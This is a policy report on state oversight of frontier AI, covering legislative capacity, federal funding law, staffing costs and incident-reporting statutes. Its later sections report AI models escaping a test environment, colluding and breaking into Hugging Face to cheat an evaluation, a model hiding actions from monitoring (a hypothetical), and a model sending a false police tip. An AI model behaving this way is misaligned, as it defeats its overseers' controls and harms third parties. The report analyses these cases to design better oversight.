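Bills are easier to count than specialists, and researchers have used bill counts to explain why states differ. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 AI bills for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. They scored each state on the age of its population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and how its residents vote.

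The study then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. This method suits a study of only 50 states because it can find several separate routes to the same result, whereas a regression would estimate how much each condition adds on average.

States tended to have many bills if they had either a younger population with Democratic-leaning voters or high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. States tended to have few bills if they had Republican-leaning voters, an older population with lower income, or an older population with a Republican governor. South Carolina, Montana and West Virginia fit all three descriptions.

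High income was part of both routes to high activity on bills that set up institutions and rules for governing AI. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and administrative strength to act, while others have both but oppose regulation. An official planning to transfer oversight should treat these barriers differently, because a grant can pay for engineers in a poor state but is unlikely to persuade a legislature that does not want them.

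The two barriers could plausibly explain the pattern, but the study did not observe either one directly. Income per person indicates how much a state could raise in taxes, but it is a poor guide to who works in the state's agencies. The description of the data is also inconsistent. The bills are dated January 2023 to October 2025 in one passage and to the 2025 session in another. Virginia appears both in a group of states with Republican governors and in a group with Democratic governors.

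Counts of AI bills also vary by source. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, about 100 of which became law or were adopted. That is well over twice the Brookings total.

In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked at which bills passed. Of the 114 governance bills, 44 (38.6 percent) passed, compared with 15.5 percent of transparency bills. Bills tended to stall in states with fewer technology workers and less advanced education, perhaps because legislators had fewer local experts to consult. But highly educated and richer states had more bills fail, which Denford and colleagues attribute to more ambitious drafting and more organized opposition. Passage rates therefore do not rise steadily with capacity, and a state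 that passes few bills may have plenty of expertise.

### Laws that states passed and did not carry out

Passing a law is little evidence that a state can enforce it. In 2023 California's legislature told the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. The department polled agencies with two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, points to several systems that seem to contradict this, including an algorithm that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud. Some of her other examples, such as a chatbot for students applying for financial aid, may fall outside the law's definition, but the fraud score is much harder to exclude because it can affect whether someone receives benefits.

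California would rank near the top on income, legislative resources and number of AI bills, yet it failed at the fairly simple task of asking its own agencies what software they use. Siegel Singh argues that the state needed technical staff inside government to carry out the law. More careful instructions to the agencies might also have helped. The federal government gave its agencies guidance for a similar inventory, though many still left systems out at first.

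Braidwood (2026), who runs a company that sells AI compliance products, reports that a state audit in December 2025 found New York City's enforcement of its law on AI hiring tools ineffective. Three-quarters of the calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. The city needed a working process for getting complaints to the right office, not more engineers. An official can test that process in an afternoon by placing a few calls.

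### Six states compared

The table below shows these indicators, with West Virginia representing small, low-income states. "Not researched" does not mean that a state has no staff or money for the work.

| State | Main legal powers over AI developers | Staff and money for AI oversight | Regular legislative session | AI bill activity in Denford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports, safety frameworks and confidential risk summaries | 10 positions and about $2.8 million, proposed for 2026–27 | Full time | High |
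| New York | Incident reports, registration, quarterly risk assessments and rulemaking | First full-time DIGIT hire in September 2026; budget not researched | Full time | High |
| Illinois | Incident reports, safety protocols and independent audits | Not researched | Close to full time | High |
| Texas | Attorney general can demand information under a 2025 AI law | Not researched | 140 days every two years | Low for bills protecting individuals |
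| Utah | Disclosure rules for some uses of generative AI | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy since 2024; staff and budget not researched | 45 days a year | Low for bills protecting individuals and for transparency |
| West Virginia | General consumer protection law; AI-specific powers not researched | Not researched | 60 days a year | Low |

Utah shows why the last column is a weak guide to capacity. Utah falls into low-activity groups for two types of bill, yet it set up a dedicated AI office well before New York did. It designed that office largely to work with companies that want to try out AI products, so the office would need different staff to investigate a frontier developer. Still, the office gives Utah officials who already deal with AI companies, which a state with more bills may not have.

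### Comparison with national institutes

Two national bodies do the kind of technical work that states would need to do in the hardest cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology department. Both test frontier models, often with access that developers provide voluntarily before release.

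Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its own AI institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. California's proposed $2.8 million is a little over a quarter of the American figure and a small fraction of the British one, though the comparison is rough because neither is a current annual budget. California's money would pay mainly for receiving reports and bringing legal cases, while much of the institutes' money goes to testing models.

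This difference would matter more if California expanded its duties. On November 18, 2026, the state released recommendations for setting baseline safety standards, ordering the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, and capping the use of AI to develop more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Four outside experts, three of them professors and one a former technology executive and White House official, advised on the recommendations. Advisers like these can help design a policy over several months, but an emergency shutdown order would need staff who could judge within hours whether a developer had lost control of a model, and who could defend that judgment in court against the developer's engineers. Independent verification organizations, which California is also setting up, might supply some of that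 expertise, but the state would still need people who could tell whether the verifiers were right.

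## Paying for the transferred work

California's proposed $2.8 million for SB 53 would come from the state's own budget, although most of the people the law protects live elsewhere. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 (UMRA) is meant to stop Congress from making states pay for national policy. But the act covers orders to the states, and Congress has given them no orders on AI.

### What the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act covers

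An unfunded mandate is a duty that one level of government places on another without paying for it. State and local officials campaigned against these mandates in the 1980s and early 1990s, when Congress was relying less on voluntary grants and more on requirements backed by penalties. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (UMRA) makes Congress look at the cost of a mandate before voting, but it does not ban unfunded mandates.

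The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, does most of the work. CBO treats part of a bill as a mandate on state governments if it does one of three things:

- It imposes an "enforceable duty", which CBO takes to mean that states must do something or must not do it.
- It cuts money that Congress had authorized to cover an existing mandate.
- It tightens the conditions of certain large benefit programs, or cuts their funding, and states have no flexibility to adjust the program in response.

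After a committee approves a bill, CBO estimates what its mandates would cost all state, local and tribal governments together, and whether that total would exceed an annual threshold in any of the mandates' first five fiscal years. The threshold was $50 million in 1996 and rises with inflation. CBO's *H.R. 2675, Protecting Our Courts from Foreign Manipulation Act* puts it at $107 million for 2026.

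If a bill crosses the threshold without providing the money, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that the chamber's rules forbid considering the bill. If no member objects, the chamber can consider the bill as usual. In the House, a simple majority can vote to go ahead despite an objection. Sponsors can avoid the objection by funding the mandate directly, or by authorizing a specific sum for each year and including a way to shrink or end the mandate if the money falls short.

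The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) reports that CBO sent Congress 14,381 of these estimates between 1996 and 2020. CBO found mandates on state, local or tribal governments in 1,615 cases, and costs above the threshold in 127. The low number may mean that the act deters expensive mandates, or that its definition misses most of the ways Congress can shift costs. A determined majority can also ignore the act. Congress passed the 2025 budget law even though CBO (2025) found that it exceeded the threshold. CBO's discussion of the law's mandates mentions a new requirement that states help pay for food benefits.

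CBO's method does not show the full cost to weaker states. The act requires CBO to assume that governments comply as efficiently as possible, so a state that wastes half of what it spends would pay about twice its share of the estimate. CBO also compares one national total with the threshold, and a total that looks small can include heavy costs for a few states.

UMRA's exclusions are broad, covering provisions on national security, emergency aid, discrimination and individual constitutional rights. They also generally cover grant conditions and duties that come with joining voluntary programs. A separate part of the act requires federal agencies to estimate the cost of their regulations, but it exempts independent agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission. If the commission adopted the AI disclosure standard that Trump's December order told it to consider, it would not have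 to estimate the cost to states.

### Whether a federal withdrawal counts as a mandate

A federal withdrawal that leaves states with AI oversight would almost certainly not count as a federal mandate. No state has a federal duty to oversee frontier developers, so a state that did nothing would break no federal law. The second part of the definition does not apply either, because there is no existing AI mandate whose funding Congress could cut. When devolution happens by default, there is usually no bill whose costs CBO could estimate or that members of Congress could object to.

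Congress made this choice knowingly. In 1994 a federal advisory commission on relations between levels of government listed the ways the federal government creates costs for states, including regulatory delays and failure to enforce federal rules. State and local officials generally wanted the new law to cover the whole list, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress settled on a narrower definition.

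A law that took AI oversight away from the states, by contrast, would count as a mandate. States cannot avoid preemption, so UMRA treats it as an enforceable duty. The point of order would still probably not apply, because UMRA measures what states must spend or what revenue they lose, and a state that stops enforcing a law usually saves money. The June House draft's enforcement clause would not count as a mandate, since it gives attorneys general a power they need not use.

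### The rule against commandeering

Congress could not order states to oversee AI, even if it paid the full cost. In three decisions, the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not "commandeer" state governments, meaning it may not order them to make laws or run programs on its behalf.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court considered a law that pushed states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste. A state that missed the final deadline had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any damage it caused. The Court struck down that requirement but upheld the law's financial incentives. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned in part that forcing states to carry out federal policy weakens accountability, because voters blame state officials for unpopular decisions that Congress made.

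*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officials. A federal gun law had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. The task was temporary and fairly small, but the Court refused to weigh the burden against the benefit. Justice Antonin Scalia added that members of Congress could otherwise take credit for solving a problem without asking taxpayers to fund the solution.

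In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court applied the rule to prohibitions. Congress had barred states from legalizing sports betting, and the Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order a legislature to pass one. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private parties or giving them rights. Some AI preemption proposals would block state laws without setting any federal rule for developers, so their supporters would have to argue that the proposals give developers a right to be free of state regulation. That argument could succeed, because the Court reads the Airline Deregulation Act as giving airlines a similar right.

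### What Congress can offer instead

Congress can still pay states to do the work. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The conditions have to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion. The Court first found compulsion in 2012, because Congress had threatened to take all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the program. That funding was more than a tenth of an average state's budget, while the highway money at risk in *Dole* was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's.

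An AI oversight grant would be tiny by comparison, so that objection wouldn't apply. But a state could easily refuse such a small grant, and a legislature opposed to regulation probably would.

Congress can also set national standards and let each state choose whether to enforce them in place of a federal agency. It does this for workplace safety, and matches part of what participating states spend. A state that declines saves the money, and its residents still get federal enforcement. Frontier AI has no federal enforcement to fall back on, because no federal agency has the legal power to inspect developers. If Congress made the same offer for AI today, a state could decline and leave the standards unenforced.

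### Three earlier duties and who paid for them

The REAL ID Act of May 2005 set security standards for driver's licenses. Congress avoided the commandeering rule by barring federal agencies, including airport security, from accepting licenses that fell short. States had until May 2008 to comply. State associations estimated the cost at $11 billion over five years, and the Department of Homeland Security later estimated it at $3.9 billion over eleven. Federal grants through 2011 came to about $260 million, roughly 7 percent of the department's estimate. Maine's legislature voted in January 2007 to refuse, and about half the states eventually passed laws or resolutions against the program. Airports began enforcing the standards on May 7, 2025, seventeen years after the original deadline.

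Money was only one cause of the delay. Many legislators also objected to what they saw as a national identity card. Poverty and small size do not explain which states fell behind. When the department named the first thirteen states to meet the standards, in December 2012, West Virginia and Wyoming were on the list and California and New York were not. Much of the cost of REAL ID was lower in small states because they had fewer licenses to reissue and fewer offices to refit, but the cost of an AI oversight team does not fall with population in the same way.

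A 1975 special education law guaranteed children with disabilities a suitable public education and authorized federal grants of up to 40 percent of the national average spending per pupil for each child served. Congress has never appropriated that much. The federal share reached about 18 percent in the mid-2000s and about 33 percent in 2009, with one-time stimulus money. It has since fallen to 13 percent or less, or a little over $14 billion a year. Funding the full 40 percent would take at least three times as much.

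States and school districts pay the difference, and they cannot cut services to fit the grant, because the law gives each child an enforceable right. This is hardest on poor states, which must raise the missing money from a smaller tax base. The formula does little to correct for that. When Congress adds money above a 1999 baseline, 85 percent of the increase is distributed by the number of children in each state and only 15 percent by child poverty. The program is legally voluntary, but New Mexico, the last state to stay out, joined in the mid-1980s after advocates sued it under a separate disability rights law.

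After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which required states to replace outdated voting equipment, offer provisional ballots and keep a statewide list of voters. The act authorized $3.86 billion, and Congress had provided more than $3 billion of it by 2010. States had to add only 5 percent to the main grants. Each state was guaranteed at least half a percent of that money, which greatly helped small states such as Wyoming, with less than 0.2 percent of the country's population. Mississippi, one of the poorest states, bought new touch-screen machines for most of its counties. Punch cards and lever machines had nearly disappeared by 2010.

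Congress then provided no new grants under the act from 2011 to 2017. When it approved another $380 million for election security in 2018, many of the original machines were more than ten years old. The act shows that prompt federal money can bring poor and small states up to a common standard within a few years. Keeping them there takes money every year, especially for AI oversight, where nearly all of the cost is salaries.

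### The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program

The closest existing model for an AI grant is a program that Congress created in 2021 to help states and local governments protect their computer systems. It had $1 billion over four years: $200 million in 2022, $400 million in 2023, $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025. *Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the program worked.

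Every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico received at least 1 percent of each year's money, and four smaller territories received 0.25 percent each. Those minimums added up to 53 percent, so more than half of the money went out without regard to population. In 2023 even the smallest state was due $4 million. But states had to pass at least 80 percent on to local governments, which left about $800,000 for the state.

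Recipients also had to pay a share of the cost, which was 10 percent in 2022 and 20 percent in 2023, and was due to reach 40 percent in 2025. A rising share is meant to prepare governments to carry on alone, but it leaves poor communities with the largest share to pay just as federal support is ending. GAO interviewed officials in seven states and two territories, including West Virginia and Puerto Rico, and six of the nine offices reported trouble with the matching rule. One official said that small communities, unlike large ones, could not absorb the cost. The Department of Homeland Security could waive the rule for economic hardship, and at least one office got a waiver for both 2022 and 2023.

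Of the 56 eligible governments, 54 still applied for money in the first year and 55 in the second. By August 2024, nearly two years after the program opened, the department had provided only about $172 million for 839 projects, less than a third of the money for the first two years. The department let governments apply before they had chosen projects, then held the funds until they chose them. Eight of the nine offices had struggled with their first application, partly because their grants staff were inexperienced or had left. A state that is short of experts may also lack people who can apply for the money to hire them.

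The choice of projects suggests that this kind of grant is a poor way to build a permanent team. Governments planned to spend about $22 million on new equipment and $8 million on outside contractors. Projects purely for incident response came to about $1 million, although some mixed projects may have included it. A four-year grant suits purchases better than hiring, because a state that creates a permanent position must find other money for it in year five. Seven of the nine offices told GAO they were worried about this.

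The program's authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown, but StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants funding remains unclear* (2025) noted that the deal included no new grant money. According to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal* (2026), a further extension kept the authority in force through September 2026.

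The House passed a long-term renewal of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program by unanimous consent on November 18, 2025, according to the National Association of Counties' *Reauthorize state and local cybersecurity grant program*. The Senate never passed it. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that state and local associations asked the Senate in June for $300 million to cover one year, while the federal government was also cutting support for a shared cybersecurity center that states rely on. In early November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the program, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

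This program was popular and had support from both parties, but it ran out of money after four years. A state that builds an AI team on federal grants should expect the grants to run out too and decide in advance which positions it would keep.

### What a minimal state team would cost

The example below estimates the cost of a team of five: two model testers, an incident investigator, a lawyer and a compliance analyst. The salaries are national medians for the closest occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2024 data, rounded to the nearest thousand. Benefits are 38 percent of total compensation, which is typical for state and local government. The last two costs are assumptions.

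| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Two model evaluators at $141,000 | $282,000 |
| One incident investigator | $125,000 |
| One lawyer | $151,000 |
| One compliance analyst | $78,000 |
| Benefits | $390,000 |
| Computing and outside experts | $300,000 |
| Office space, equipment, travel and training | $125,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,451,000** |

This comes to about $290,000 per position, close to the $309,000 that California budgeted for each position at its Office of Emergency Services. Five people is a minimal team. They could not run a major lawsuit, and they would need an on-call rota to answer urgent reports at night, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees.

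The cost is nearly the same in every state, because a model is equally hard to evaluate in Cheyenne and in Sacramento, but smaller states have fewer taxpayers to share it. The next table shows the cost per resident, along with two variations. In the first, the two evaluators earn $300,000 each, which is closer to what developers offer. In the second, the salaries stay at their original level and the federal government pays 60 percent of the cost, the share it was due to pay in the cybersecurity program's last year.

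| Annual cost per resident | California (39.4 million people) | West Virginia (1.77 million) | Wyoming (588,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic team | 3.7 cents | 82 cents | $2.47 |
| Evaluators paid $300,000 | 5.0 cents | $1.11 | $3.34 |
| Basic team with a 60 percent federal grant | 1.5 cents | 33 cents | 99 cents |

A resident of Wyoming would pay 67 times as much as a resident of California for the same team. The federal grant covers the same percentage everywhere, so it lowers both amounts but leaves the ratio unchanged. To close the gap, Congress would have to pay a larger share in small states or give every state a flat sum.

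Wyoming could afford $2.47 per resident a year, but its legislature might find it harder to justify what residents would get in return. No frontier developer has its headquarters there, and five specialists might wait a long time for an incident that specifically required them. Their work on a model's general safety would mostly benefit other states. West Virginia has a lower cost per resident but also lower incomes. A formula based only on population would favor Wyoming, which is small but fairly rich, so a grant meant to help weak states should also take income into account.

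Fifty of these teams would cost about $73 million a year, less than a third of the cybersecurity program's average. The commandeering rule would bar Congress from ordering every state to set up such a team, but the point of order for expensive mandates would not apply because the total is below UMRA's $107 million threshold.

### Charging developers instead of taxpayers

States could also charge the companies they oversee, as regulators often do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, and the New York department that houses DIGIT covers its costs through charges on banks and insurers. If six frontier developers split the cost of the five-person team, each would pay about $242,000 a year. The strictest duties in California's law apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fee would be less than 0.05 percent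 of that revenue.

Oates's theory predicts that states will provide too little oversight. Fees could correct this, because developers can pass them on to customers across the country, who are roughly the same people who benefit. But a state might then buy too much oversight, because most of the people paying cannot vote there. If all fifty states charged for their own teams, each developer would owe about $12 million a year for largely duplicate work.

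Fees also work less well for the states that most need the money. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution's commerce clause, a state's charge on interstate business has to be fairly apportioned, and a developer could argue that its fee should reflect how much business it does in the state. If California charged enough to pay for one team and Wyoming charged the same rate per resident, Wyoming would collect about $22,000, which would not cover one salary. A fee based on the cost of the office would raise enough, but developers would have more reason to challenge it in court. California also limits fees through a 2010 ballot measure, under which a regulatory fee that exceeds the reasonable cost of the regulation counts as a tax and needs a two-thirds vote in the legislature.

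Relying on a handful of companies can also make the office's budget unstable. If two of six developers merged or fell below the law's thresholds, the others would have to pay more or the office would have to shrink. The companies might also gain influence over the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for product reviews since 1992, and the money has helped it work faster. But Congress has to renew those fees every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry that pays them. A state can reduce this leverage by setting the fee in statute and keeping a reserve that covers at least a year of the office's budget. It could also pay for the core staff from general taxes and use fees for costs that rise with the number of developers, such as computing and outside experts.

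## Receiving and responding to AI incidents

Frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 1, 2026. The same duty begins in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. Responding to a report takes six steps.

| Step | What the office does | Skill it needs most | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receives the report, logs the time and asks for missing facts | Reliable administration, with someone on call at night | Reports wait unread or go to the wrong office |
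| Triage | Decides which reports need action first | Enough knowledge of AI models to judge what could happen next | An urgent report waits behind routine ones |
| Technical verification | Checks the developer's explanation against logs and tests | Engineers who have tested or attacked models | The office repeats the developer's account and later has to correct it |
| Warning others | Tells the people and organizations at risk | Contacts in other governments and companies | Victims learn of the incident from the news, or months late |
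| Containment | Makes sure someone stops the harm and fixes the fault | Experience of responding to cyberattacks | The same behavior returns after the developer reports a fix |
| Learning | Looks for patterns and recommends changes | Data analysis | Other developers have the same failure |

Almost any state could handle intake, which takes a monitored inbox and a phone rota, but few have the engineers for verification.

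### What the three laws require

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. On incident reporting, the statutes are very close. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

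- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

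Catastrophic risk has the same meaning as in the June House draft.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. The table draws on the Illinois act, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and California's reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
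| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | DIGIT | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
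| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| First annual summary due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The duty to report applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including companies too small for the laws' stricter requirements. But only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty for failing to report. A hospital or city harmed by an incident has no duty to report it. It can use the form for members of the public, but the state offices are required to review only the developers' reports.

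New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer that tests an unreleased model entirely in California could argue that it doesn't have to send New York a report about that model.

Illinois sends every report to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, while DIGIT only has to consider forwarding reports to New York's attorney general. The Illinois arrangement lets enforcement start sooner, but it may also make developers more guarded in their initial reports, because their lawyers will know that the attorney general could take them to court.

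States may send reports to the federal government, but a state law cannot make a federal agency analyze them or send anything back. Like California's SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws let a developer comply by meeting a federal reporting standard that the state designates. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California and Illinois would not, so their offices could not learn of incidents from those reports unless federal officials chose to pass them on. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, which makes a designation there less likely.

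### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a developer finds out at 9:00 on Monday, January 4, 2027, that it lost control of one of its models overnight and that the model disabled hospital equipment, injuring a patient. The event is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and customers use the model in all three states, so the developer has to report it in each one.

| Deadline | Who must know by then |
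|---|---|
| Tuesday, January 5, 9:00 | An appropriate authority, if other patients are in imminent danger (all three laws) |
| Thursday, January 7, 9:00 | DIGIT in New York; the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois |
| Tuesday, January 19 | Cal OES in California |

Cal OES could hear about the incident 12 days after the other two states, even though several frontier developers are headquartered in California. But the developer would probably send all three reports together, since it would already have written one.

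The 24-hour notice does not solve this problem. The developer can give it to any suitable authority, such as the local police, and the police may not know that a state AI office exists. A state could fix this cheaply by giving police departments and emergency dispatchers a number to call.

The deadlines also depend on when the reporting period starts. Suppose that on Monday the developer's staff have suspicious logs and news of the hospital's failure, and they confirm the connection at 9:00 on Friday, January 8. Illinois's 72 hours start when the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which may well have been Monday. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If discovery happened on Friday, the deadline moves to January 23.

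New York's statute allows two starting points and does not specify which one governs. The developer could argue for the later one, which would give it until 9:00 on January 11. Illinois avoided the ambiguity by leaving out the reference to a determination. New York could resolve it with a regulation.

With their 72-hour deadlines, New York and Illinois will tend to get earlier but less complete reports than California, because a developer may not yet know why its model failed. Early reports are more useful for warning others but a poor basis for deciding what went wrong. All three laws say that a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more, so the incomplete report could be the only one the state receives.

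### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI itself made the incident public. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state has since gone to court over it.

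The loss-of-control provision covers only incidents "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but public accounts describe no injuries. The provision on model weights also requires death or bodily injury. The catastrophic risk provision requires harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far beyond anything reported in this case.

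The provision on deception is harder to rule out because it does not require an injury. Models that leave a test environment have escaped some of their developer's controls. But exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception, and Hugging Face was not the developer. The behavior must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that a break-in without human direction demonstrates this, while a developer could answer that the break-in was only a means of passing a test. Resolving the dispute would require someone who understands both the statute and the models.

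California's legislature narrowed the definition of an incident late in the process. In the bill's last week, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed concessions to opponents, including one that limited certain types of incident to those that actually result in harm. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

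New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition. This makes compliance easier, since a developer can use one test to decide whether an event is reportable. But it also means an event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be reportable in any of the three states in 2027. If one of them had used a broader definition, officials could have compared which incidents were reported under each.

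On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

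The word "could" would bring in near misses, which the current definition mostly excludes. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. But OpenAI's wording would still seem to exclude some incidents, such as a model shutting down another company's servers without exposing any confidential information.

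OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the change. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed said the request might hold back competitors, who may find it harder to pay for monitoring. This is a reason to examine the monitoring requirement carefully, but it is a much weaker objection to a broader reporting duty, since a short report about a known break-in costs little to write.

Broader reporting would burden the state more than the developers. If developers had to report every unauthorized action by a model, California's proposed team of two could spend most of its time on trivial cases. A narrower rule would require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorized access to a system outside its developer's control, even if no one is harmed. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring a report each time a model misbehaved inside a test.

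### Sorting reports and checking them

Under the laws, a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. The states' forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved a model's internal use. The laws do not require questions about whether the harm is still going on, which systems it has affected, or what the developer has done about it. Officials need those answers first when they sort reports, so the offices should add these questions to their forms.

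Suppose a state office receives two reports at once. In one, a model misdirected a warehouse robot, which injured a worker, and the warehouse has switched the robot off. In the other, a model hid its actions from its developer's monitoring. No one is hurt, but copies of the model are still running on the developer's network. A clerk who sorted the reports by injury would deal with the warehouse first, but an engineer would probably start by calling the developer, because the failure may be continuing and nobody knows how far it has spread.

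*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, includes triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A state can prepare by writing its triage rules before the first serious report arrives and testing them on invented cases.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming three contact people. The first is responsible for answering the government's questions, which makes follow-up calls easier. California's incident-reporting section has no such requirement, so Cal OES should ask developers to provide the same list voluntarily.

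Verification is harder. An investigator would want the full record of the model's actions, its instructions, its permissions, and its version, so that someone could run it again under the same conditions. The reporting sections of the three laws do not require developers to include any of this with a report. The office can ask for it, or turn to an attorney general with investigative powers.

The first account of an incident can also be incomplete, even when the developer is open about it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. In August, its staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Constantin describes a breakout that had gone on for months before the hack. An office that closed its file in July would have underestimated how long the problem had lasted. Offices should therefore set a date,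 perhaps 30 days after the first report, to ask the developer what has changed.

Illinois's independent audits may help from 2028, when large developers must start commissioning them. But the audit requirement covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. Auditors will look at how a developer says it identifies and responds to incidents, but will not necessarily check whether it reported every one.

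### Warning the people affected

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

The damage seems to have been small, but the police could not have known that on their own. A false tip about a murder can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. To rule this out, someone has to find the tip, see who read it, and check whether anyone acted on it. That work can't start until the developer contacts the police, because a message from a model looks much like one from a person.

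A state frontier law would not have helped Philadelphia. Illinois is only the third state to place comprehensive duties on frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Pennsylvania is not one of the other two. Even in those three states, the tip would not have met the definition of an incident, because it caused no injury and came nowhere near a catastrophe. OpenAI's proposed wording does not seem to cover it either, since sending a message through a public form bypasses no security controls.

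Even when an incident qualifies, the laws require the developer to tell the state but do not require either of them to tell the victim. The 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring this, because the appropriate authority may be the local police or fire department, but it applies only when lives are at risk. Data breach laws require companies to notify the people whose data leaked, which is often how victims learn that they need to protect themselves. Legislators could add a similar duty for incidents in which a model enters or interferes with someone else's systems.

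The rules on sharing reports create another difficulty. DIGIT may send a report to other governmental entities, which would naturally include a city or another state. California and Illinois name the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but neither list includes a city in another state. Their offices could still phone the city with a warning without sharing the report. But a cautious official may hesitate without written permission, so both offices should settle in advance whether such calls are allowed.

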